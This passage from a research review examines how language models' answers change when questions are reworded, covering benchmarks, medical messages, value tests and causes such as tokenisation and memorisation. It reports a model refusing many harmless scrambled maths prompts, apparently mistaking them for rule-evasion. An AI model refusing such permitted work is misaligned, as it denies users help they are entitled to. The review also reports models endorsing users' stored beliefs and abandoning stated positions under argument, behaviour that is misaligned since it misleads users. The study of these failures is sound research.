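| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
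| Average accuracy over all wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Questions with any disagreement between wordings | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a result can be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so an incorrect answer and no attempt also count as different results.

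The study's highest mismatch rates, just over 23%, come from the two smallest Qwen3 models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, even though taking the most common result for each question left its accuracy unchanged. GPT-4.1's rate on GSM8K was only 3.1%, so the highest rates don't describe the stronger models.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the disagreement. If a question has five paraphrases and each has a 4% chance of changing the meaning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, which is more than GPT-4.1's rate of disagreement on GSM8K. One bad paraphrase will seldom change the most common result, so the mismatch rate is more reliable than the rate of any disagreement. All 13 models, weak and strong, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on GSM8K, as they might if a few paraphrases were faulty. But Faghih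 and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used a stricter check with several model judges.

Other studies have found similar offsetting changes. When the logic study added distracting statements, 14.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) sampled 30 answers to each MMLU statistics question before and after adding irrelevant context. Across 26 models, the changes in the number of correct answers were centred near zero.

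Weak models can be much less stable. *Position* (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from seven models with at most seven billion parameters. A new natural phrasing could be expected to change performance by 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

Paraphrasing can also change the ratings models give. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked models to rate how well a robot had carried out an instruction, then paraphrased the instruction. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched their ratings between failure and success on more than half of the robot's attempts. Models trained specifically to give such ratings were much more consistent.

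### How a gap of 75 points arises

The largest figures come from Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on questions from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems, using about 20 rewordings of each question. They calculated strict accuracy, which they call the worst case, and best-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct if the model answers at least one wording correctly. The average gap between the two was 74.7 points. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

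With so many wordings, rare errors can produce a large gap. Phi-4 answered every rewording correctly for 41% of the questions it had originally got right. If each question had 20 rewordings and errors were independent, a failure rate of 4.4% per rewording would produce that result. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so the true rate is probably higher, but it is still far lower than a reader might infer from the drop from 93.4% to 38.2%. Best-case scores can be just as misleading. A model that guessed at random on a question with four options would be right at least once in 21 wordings 99.8% of the time, so a high best-case score on MMLU isn't good evidence of hidden knowledge.

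Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose more answers than they gain. But a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points, which largely explains the imbalance. The share of its correct answers that a model keeps in every rewording is more informative. By this measure, the stronger model was steadier on GSM8K, where Phi-4 kept 41% and the much weaker Mistral-7B kept 6%.

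Some of the researchers' edits, such as removing content and adding ambiguity, also seem unlikely to preserve the meaning. In their main example of a failure, a problem about the thickness of four books states that the third is 5 mm thinner than the second. In the rewording, this statement is replaced by the question "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which would be correct if the rewording had turned the facts into questions.

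Language models wrote the rewordings, checked them and marked the answers. When the researchers changed which models did this work, the average share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so the method seems better suited to comparing models than to measuring how fragile any one of them is.

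### Changed numbers and scrambled mathematics

Some studies cited as evidence of sensitivity to wording also changed what the question asked. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They also wrote longer versions and versions with an irrelevant statement. The new numbers and the longer versions can change the correct answer, so only the new names and the irrelevant statements preserve meaning.

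| Edit | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change names of people, places or foods | Stays the same | Average close to the original score |
| Change the numbers | Usually changes | Lower average for almost all models |
| Add one or two conditions | Can change, and usually takes more steps | Accuracy falls with each condition |
| Add an irrelevant statement | Stays the same | Large losses for all models |

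Changing the numbers in a problem makes it a different question, so a model that then fails hasn't given inconsistent answers to the same question. It may have memorised the original problem or made an arithmetic mistake. Adding conditions also makes a problem harder for anyone. In the main test, which changed both names and numbers, GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell.

The irrelevant statements caused the biggest failures. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study, also did significantly worse. This is the same kind of test as Jia and Liang's, which used distracting sentences.

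Mirzadeh and colleagues also highlighted how much scores varied between the 50 versions of the test. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst versions were more than 12 points apart. But each version had only 100 questions. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 would typically be about 18 points apart. A gap of 12 points is therefore consistent with random errors, and doesn't show that some names or numbers were especially difficult.

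In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, but kept every number and condition. They used 13 reversible changes, such as spelling each word backwards, writing the problem back and forth across a grid, or mixing its words with those of another problem. The prompt included instructions for undoing a change when the method wasn't obvious.

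GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weight models lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety training led it to treat them as attempts to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

These tests require models to decode the text as well as do the mathematics, so they are much harder than ordinary paraphrases. On problems written back and forth in rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and an open Qwen3 model 16%. When the text ran up and down in columns, their scores fell to 65% and about 1%. Replies that ran out of space also counted as wrong. All the models did relatively well on the changes closest to ordinary rewording, which were substitutions such as "not not prime" for "prime".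 The open models' large drops in score therefore don't mean that they would fail on half of all reworded problems.

### Reasoning and newer models

Reasoning before answering usually makes models more stable, but the size of the effect varies. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with three of the most harmful word-level edits. Step-by-step reasoning reduced its average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, although it raised accuracy. Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. Averaged over the four benchmarks, both size and reasoning made answers more consistent, though the reasoning models still gave different answers to some paraphrases.

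Ordinary paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score with minimal reasoning more than scrambled text lowered GPT-5.4's score at its highest reasoning setting. Because the two results come from different models and different benchmarks, they don't show whether reasoning caused the difference. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to run one model on the same questions at several reasoning settings.

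Newer models aren't always more consistent across rewordings. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had models bid in auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Claude Sonnet 5 did so when given the standard rules, but its bids missed that value by 8.7 on average when the same rules were restated as a menu. The older GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid correctly with both descriptions.

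Few published tests cover models released since mid-2026, and those that do mostly use questions without a correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to describe creatures on another planet and scored how far the descriptions departed from life on Earth. The researchers reworded the request in five ways, such as changing "imagine" to "picture" or "creature" to "organism", and compared the models' average scores and ranking between wordings. Each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording, so small differences could be due to chance.

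*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, situations that required choosing whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of these prompts, and the researchers kept the 262 that two other models accepted as equivalent. They found no statistically reliable change in how often the tested models put the living being first. This result covers only the overall share of choices, so individual choices could still have flipped in both directions.

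Neither study measured how often a rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one. We can't infer that rate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 from the drops in score of GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, especially since GPT-5.4 had already handled far more drastic changes to the text.

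## Wording in everyday use and in tests of model conduct

In most benchmark studies, a program or a language model rewords clearly written exam questions. People who ask a chatbot for help write their own questions, often with typing errors, strong emotion or missing details. Researchers have studied such questions mostly in medicine, where a changed answer can affect whether someone sees a doctor.

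### Patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited 61 questions about cancer care and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Simple programs added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in hesitant or dramatic language, and removed or swapped the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get further clinical resources.

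A model's advice can change even when it gets the same message twice, so the researchers sampled extra replies to the original messages, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted that rate. The table shows the additional changes, in percentage points, for the edits that did not alter gender.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
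| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Typing errors thus changed the advice about home care for about 7 more patients in every 100 than repeating the question did. Some of these changes could do harm. Dramatic language raised the rate of wrong switches to recommending home care by 5.9 points, judged against clinicians' answers. Yet overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other switches corrected mistakes.

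Dramatic language may change a case's meaning, since a doctor could reasonably take "unbearable" pain more seriously than "bad" pain. To check this, researchers can compare models' answers with those of clinicians who read the same edited cases. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) made this comparison using the same three questions about care, and found that changes of style and gender altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. The models therefore seem to react to tone more than medical practice would justify.

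In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions, each written in English and Chinese, in formal and casual style, and with and without medical vocabulary. All five models gave slightly less complete answers to the versions without medical vocabulary. For formal English questions, the difference was between 0.08 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale of missing information. The choice of model mattered more than the vocabulary, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 points worse than the next-worst model across all prompts. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

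Some of this small difference may also be legitimate, because the technical versions not only used medical terms but also gave clearer context, which specified more precisely what the answer should cover. Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and found preliminary evidence that the models ranked similarly on these posts and on the benchmark. That supports using the benchmark to compare models, but it doesn't show how wording affected the answers, because the posts were not rewordings of one another.

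### Hopeful and doubtful questions

People often reveal the answer they expect in how they word a question. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", where X is a treatment and Y a condition. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same summaries of clinical trials with both versions of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recorded each answer's conclusion about the trial evidence.

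The models' conclusions matched for 72.0% of the pairs with opposite framing. As a baseline, the models also answered the same positive question twice, and their conclusions matched only 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement between opposite framings therefore appeared even without a change of wording.

The remaining difference of 4.2 points is statistically reliable, but its cause is less certain. The baseline repeated only positive questions. Negative questions may produce more variable answers, which would lower agreement even if framing didn't push the models towards a particular conclusion. Repeating the negative questions too would show whether this explains the difference. Answers became more inconsistent in longer conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view.

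Yun and colleagues also compared the texts of the answers, using measures such as how many citations and numbers they shared. These measures differed little between answers to oppositely framed questions and answers to the same question asked again. Two answers can cite the same trials in similar words and still disagree about whether the treatment works.

### Dialect

The evidence on dialect is weaker. Otmakhova and colleagues tested versions in Singaporean English, but GPT-4o wrote them, so the flip rates may not apply to what speakers of Singaporean English write.

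Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models also associate African American English with racial stereotypes. A model could do this and still have perfect strict accuracy and consistency on factual questions asked in both dialects. Speakers of African American English could still get worse treatment wherever the model has to judge a person.

### When people ask in their own words

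In all these experiments, the researchers fixed what the patient wanted to know. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people 396 questions from MMLU and let them consult either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B however they liked. They also put every question directly to both models 50 times, without restricting the form of the answer.

A model's accuracy when tested alone differed from the accuracy of people using it by an average of 10 percentage points across subjects and models. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 points when they were tested alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them.

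To find out why, Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong, although GPT-4o had answered it correctly all 50 times. In 36% of the conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person still submitted a wrong one. In 21% it gave a wrong answer, and in 43% it gave no clear answer.

In 69% of these conversations, the person did not begin with a close copy of the question. Many asked something related but different, or left out information needed to solve the problem. These changes alter the question's meaning, so a model that then fails is not being oversensitive to wording.

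People's own prompts sometimes helped too. Some people reached the right answer on questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong when tested alone, and in about half of those conversations GPT-4o had given them the answer.

Bean and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. Language models did well on medical questions by themselves, but members of the public who used them did poorly. Yun and colleagues think vague or incomplete questions were the likely cause. The result reflects the whole interaction and not only the wording, since a patient may leave out a symptom, which gives the model a different case, or disregard good advice.

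Data from real users can show how people write and how often they end up with wrong answers. But such data can't easily show that wording caused an error, because people who write differently also tend to know different things and ask about different problems. An experiment that changes only the wording can show that it caused the error, but because the researcher chooses the edits, the experiment doesn't show how often users would meet the problem. The 7-point change in advice about home care, for example, applies only to messages with typing errors like those the program added.

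A researcher could use the ChatBench conversations to estimate how much a model's answers vary with people's wording and how much they vary when the same message is repeated. The dataset has 7,336 conversations for 396 questions, or about 18 per question. The researcher could select the opening messages that contain everything needed for the answer, then send each one several times to a single model in new chats. If the answers differed more between people's messages than between repeats of the same message, the extra variation would come from the wording people really use.

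### Questions about a model's values

When researchers use a political questionnaire to describe a model, they cannot rely on accuracy to check whether its replies reflect a stable view, because the questions have no correct answers. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that language models' answers to such a questionnaire changed with its phrasing. If a model agrees with a statement in one phrasing and disagrees with it in another, the results of a single run may reflect the phrasing as much as the model.

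In a paraphrase control, researchers reword their questions and check whether the main result changes. Three behavioural benchmarks from 2026 included such a control.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that remember facts about their users. In one case, the assistant has stored that a user fears deep water, and some models bring up the phobia when the user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. Other cases test whether a model endorses a belief the user once expressed. The table shows how often some of the models failed on 50 cases before and after paraphrasing.

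| Failure | Model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an irrelevant memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 34% |
| Uses an irrelevant memory | Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 64% |
| Uses an irrelevant memory | Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 76% |
| Endorses a stored belief | GPT-5.2 | 52% | 52% |
| Endorses a stored belief | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to find cases that made models fail. Paraphrasing those cases did not sharply reduce the failures, which is good evidence that the failures did not depend on the exact wording the search found.

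The control results give less information about individual cases. Gemini 3 Pro endorsed the stored belief in every case under both wordings, so none of its results flipped. GPT-5.2 failed on 26 of the 50 cases under each wording, but not necessarily the same 26, so anywhere from 0 to 48 cases could have flipped.

The benchmark's main score can also hide changes in failure rates that are already high, because a case counts as a failure if any of three responses fails. If a paraphrase lowered the chance of failure from 80% to 60% per response, and the responses were independent, the share of failed cases would fall only from 99% to 94%.

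### A stable result with wide margins

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested whether models would help a person or animal in no danger before saving an object. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-reader falls in beside it. The model must say whether it would first lead the dog out or retrieve the e-reader. Four human raters chose the object in every prompt of this kind, but all nine models sometimes chose the person or animal. The table gives the rates for the four models in the paraphrase control.

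| Model | Chose the living being, original | Chose the living being, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% |

The main finding still holds because every rate remains well above the raters' rate of zero. The control is too imprecise to show that wording has no effect. For Jev 1.13, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

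Counting how often rewording changes the choice on individual prompts would also require a baseline for how often choices change when the wording stays the same. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given each original prompt four times, it switched between the two choices at least once on 35% of them. Some choices would therefore be expected to change after rewording even if the new words had no effect.

### Agreement on individual items

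Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, reported results for individual items. Their benchmark presents a position, such as a commitment to avoiding harm, and then a philosophical argument against it. One argument is that a stable value is only a story constructed after the fact. Four models received each of 90 arguments in three phrasings, and GPT-4o judged whether the models backed away from their original positions.

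| Model | Backed away | Same outcome in all three phrasings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 23.6% | 65.3% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.2% | 61.6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 56.7% | 32% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 66.0% | 59.5% | 33% |

The last column is p³ + (1 − p)³, where p is the rate in the first column, which is the agreement we would see if a model backed away equally often on every item and its three outcomes were independent. The models' actual agreement was higher, so the particular argument matters, but they were far from consistent.

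A control based only on averages can miss sensitivity to phrasing. For Nemotron, the outcome depended on the phrasing on about 35% of the items, even though the rate at which it backed away was nearly the same on the original items (23.3%) as over all three phrasings (23.6%).

Uncertain labels may account for much of this disagreement. Two people who labelled the same 30 responses agreed only 70% of the time on whether the model had backed away. By the figures in the table, any two phrasings gave the same outcome about as often, on 71% to 77% of items. The model hedges in many responses, and a slight difference in hedging can change the label.

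### What a paraphrase control rules out

If a benchmark's overall result stays about the same when researchers paraphrase its prompts, the result is unlikely to come from one particular phrasing. Individual answers may still change, and kinds of rewording that the researchers didn't try may still change the overall result.

It also can't detect a fault that every version shares. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the rewritten prompts had to keep the two possible actions in their original order, and the published examples put the living being first. A model that favoured the first option would have passed the control. To address this, the researchers ran a different test that replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, such as a rubber ball falling alongside a porcelain cup. All nine models chose the more fragile object at least 85% of the time, even though the published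 example lists it second. A general preference for the first option is therefore an unlikely explanation.

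## What makes models sensitive to wording

Underspecified training explains how two models with the same held-out score can respond differently to a reworded question, but not why a particular rewording makes a model fail. Researchers have proposed four causes: the new wording may be less familiar to the model, it may be split into different tokens, the model may have memorised the original question, or the model may store the answer but retrieve it only with some wordings.

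One edit can involve several of these causes at once. A typo, for example, makes a sentence rarer and also changes the tokens the model receives. A correlation between unusual wording and errors therefore can't show which cause is responsible. An experiment that changes one factor at a time gives better evidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that this biases models towards common text, even in tasks where it should make no difference how common the text is. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one right answer.

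By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The probability a model gives an output depends on how well the output fits the input, multiplied by how common the output is in general. For a perfect decoder, the fit would be zero for every wrong answer, so how common the answer is wouldn't matter. But suppose a model is unsure, and the fit is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one that is ten times as common. After multiplying, the wrong answer gets 4/4.6, or 87%, of the probability shared by the two.

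McCoy and colleagues varied how common the text was by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the result. They also compared common tasks with rare ones that were equally complex. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| What varied | Task | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
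| Task | Translate into Pig Latin, or a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

Rewording a question changes the input but usually not the correct answer, so the large effects of rare outputs don't carry over directly. Rare inputs had a weaker effect. They made GPT-4 significantly worse at encoding rot-13, but not at three similar tasks. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and only 23% of the least mentioned, but it may never have learned the missing dates, in which case rewording the question wouldn't help.

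Another of their experiments kept the calculation the same and changed only the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. That fits the familiarity explanation, because the formula usually appears in that context. But both models also improved when the prompt began "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no useful information.

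Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, measured how familiar a prompt was by its perplexity. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)).

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. More surprising text has a higher perplexity.

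Gonen and colleagues compared 94 to 178 prompts per task. When sorting news by topic, OPT-175B, a large model from 2022, was right 40.9% of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Accuracy on this task tended to be higher for prompts with lower perplexity, meaning wording more familiar to the model (correlation −0.77). On film reviews, the correlation was weak and slightly positive. The more successful news prompt also states the task more precisely by asking for a label, which could explain its higher accuracy even if familiarity had no effect.

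Similar caution applies to results about numbers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) counted how often numbers occurred in the public training data of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy at multiplication was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. But frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply, as round numbers are. The gap nearly vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. The result also concerns familiarity in general, since "24 times 18" isn't a rewording of "23 times 18".

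In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of familiar wording. They used GPT-4o mini to write ten versions of each GSM8K problem in common words and ten in rarer, more complex words. They selected the versions with the most and least frequent words, and kept the pair only if all three annotators agreed that both meant the same as the original. This left 738 of the 1,319 problems.

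| Model | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

Because both columns contain the same problems, wording must have caused the difference, unless the annotators missed changes in meaning. It is less clear that word frequency was the reason, because the annotators didn't check difficulty, and complex words can make a problem harder for people too. The scores in both columns are also surprisingly low. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 77.8% on a sample of GSM8K problems in their original wording in Faghih and colleagues' study, so something in the prompts or the scoring may have lowered the scores in both columns.

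Familiarity also doesn't seem to explain every benefit of rewording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that certain kinds of paraphrase improved five chat models' results across 120 tasks, after controlling for how close the prompts were to training data.

### How a typo changes the tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Suppose a simple tokeniser always takes the longest piece on its list that matches the upcoming text, and the list contains "number", "nu", "mer", the space and every letter.

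| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| number | number |
| nubmer | nu · b · mer |
| n umber | n · space · u · m · b · e · r |

The model receives only each token's position on the list, not the letters inside it. Swapping two letters therefore replaces one familiar entry with three others, and an extra space replaces it with seven. The model can connect these entries with "number" only if it has learned from training text how misspelled and broken words are used. Real tokenisers have far longer lists and choose pieces by more complicated rules, but small edits change their output in the same way.

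Models learn a lot about spelling. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both were right more than 99% of the time. But the written form of a problem still affected the answer. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lower-case words and 17% in words with alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD". Alternating capitals break words into unusual tokens, but they are also rare in training text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of familiarity.

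The same problem affects Liu and Chu's comparison in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), which measured how far different edits moved a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text). On a set of general instructions, typos moved the states most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenisation, because typos disrupt tokens more than synonyms do. But typos also make text harder to recognise in other ways.

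Researchers can isolate the effect of tokenisation by splitting the same text into different tokens. Zheng and colleagues did this in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) and found that models trained to follow instructions kept most of their performance. The best kept about 90% even when the text was split into single characters. An unusual split therefore does some harm by itself, but much less than one might expect from how different the tokens are.

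Golikov and colleagues list a breakdown in tokenisation as one reason open-weight models failed on the study's scrambled mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient to the same changes, so a model can evidently learn to cope with badly split text.

### Memorised test questions

A model that has seen a benchmark during training may reproduce an answer it could not work out. New wording could then stop it from recognising the question. The best way to detect this memorisation is to write new questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote more than a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of those in GSM8K.

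Several families of models did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K or trained on very similar material. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. They may still have seen GSM8K, but they could also solve problems they had not seen. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. This correlation across models is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it.

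GSM1k measures how well models do on new problems, not how they respond to new wordings of old ones. A drop on reworded questions can have causes other than memorisation, including rarer words, different tokens or a mistake in the rewording. To check whether memorisation is the cause, a researcher can apply the same kind of rewording to questions written after the model's training ended. Suppose that rewording lowers accuracy from 90% to 84% on the old benchmark and from 86% to 80% on the new questions. Rewording then lowers accuracy by six points even on questions the model can't have memorised. If accuracy on the new questions instead stays at 86%, memorisation is the more likely explanation for the drop on the old benchmark.

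The results from Faghih and colleagues suggest that memorised wording matters little for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The model's most common result across wordings was right on 93.6% of problems, almost the same as its 94.0% accuracy on the original wording. If it depended on the exact original text, it would fail most of the other wordings, and its most common result for each problem would be wrong. These results don't rule out memorisation that survives rewording.

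### Answers that a model retrieves only sometimes

When a model answers a factual question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, it may have stored the fact but have trouble recalling it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and tried to separate facts they had not stored from facts they could not recall. The leading models appeared to have stored nearly all of the facts, so most of their room for improvement was in recall. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. This evidence comes from an intervention that changed only the reasoning, although the researchers had to infer what was stored from the models' answers.

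Faghih and colleagues found a related benefit when a model itself paraphrased a question and used the paraphrases to choose its answer. This partly recovered answers it had missed with the original wording.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation, and trained a new probe for each version. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements and fell as the edits raised the statements' perplexity.

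The separation between true and false fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in the original wording. Haller and colleagues conclude that the stored knowledge itself is tied to wording, which goes against the idea that the knowledge stays intact and only retrieval fails. But a probe examines the model's state at one position in the text, so it could miss information held elsewhere. Perplexity doesn't fully explain the result, because translation into French or Spanish worsened the probes' performance more than other edits did, without measurably raising perplexity.

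### Changing the hidden states

Probes show that hidden states differ between wordings, but not that the differences cause errors. To test that, researchers have to change the states and see whether the answer changes. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) did this with a method called activation patching. They took 677 GSM8K problems and replaced people's names or rewrote numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". For each of three models, they selected 60 problems that the model had got right before the edit and wrong after it. They ran the model on both versions, then ran it again on the reworded version, this time replacing the states for the changed words at one layer with those from the original.

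| Model | Problems that flipped from right to wrong | Flips that patching corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues infer that the effect of wording passes through a narrow part of Llama 3 and spreads more widely through the other two. The zero for Qwen is odd because, if an edit only changes a name and the tokens line up, replacing the changed words' states at the earliest layer amounts to giving the model the original question. An edit that changes the number of tokens breaks this alignment, so the zero may partly reflect the method.

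The flip rates may also be too high, because some flips may come from the way a program extracted the answers. Changing the format of numbers made Qwen2.5 7B fail on 39.6% of problems, whereas in Faghih and colleagues' study, full paraphrases lowered its average accuracy only from 91.0% to 84.8%. Han and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by adding the average difference between the models' internal states for original and reworded problems. This corrected only 12% of Llama 3's flips, 7% of Qwen's and 5% of Mistral's, so finding where an error can be reversed did not provide a general repair.

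Liu and Chu studied eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters. If h is the hidden state for one prompt and Δh its difference from the state for an equivalent prompt, then approximately

|Δ log P(answer)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(answer)‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where ∇ log P(answer) measures how strongly the answer's log probability responds to small changes in h. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which drew pictures of the same class together. But for the classifier they scaled every state to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2, and they evidently did not do this for the language models. States usually get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance between them even if their directions stayed the same.

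A large difference between the model's hidden states for the two wordings, ‖Δh‖, makes a large change in the answer possible but does not guarantee one. Liu and Chu provide stronger evidence by forcing the two states to be equal at one layer, which made the models less sensitive to wording. This shows that the difference in states carries the effect of the wording to the answer, but it does not explain why the states differ.

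Two other studies suggest why such findings are hard to turn into repairs. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a Qwen model that became less confident when a physics problem contained a distracting cue. Switching off one attention head, a small component of the network, made the model more confident with the cue than without it. The experiment added a cue rather than paraphrasing the problem, and accuracy on other problems barely changed.

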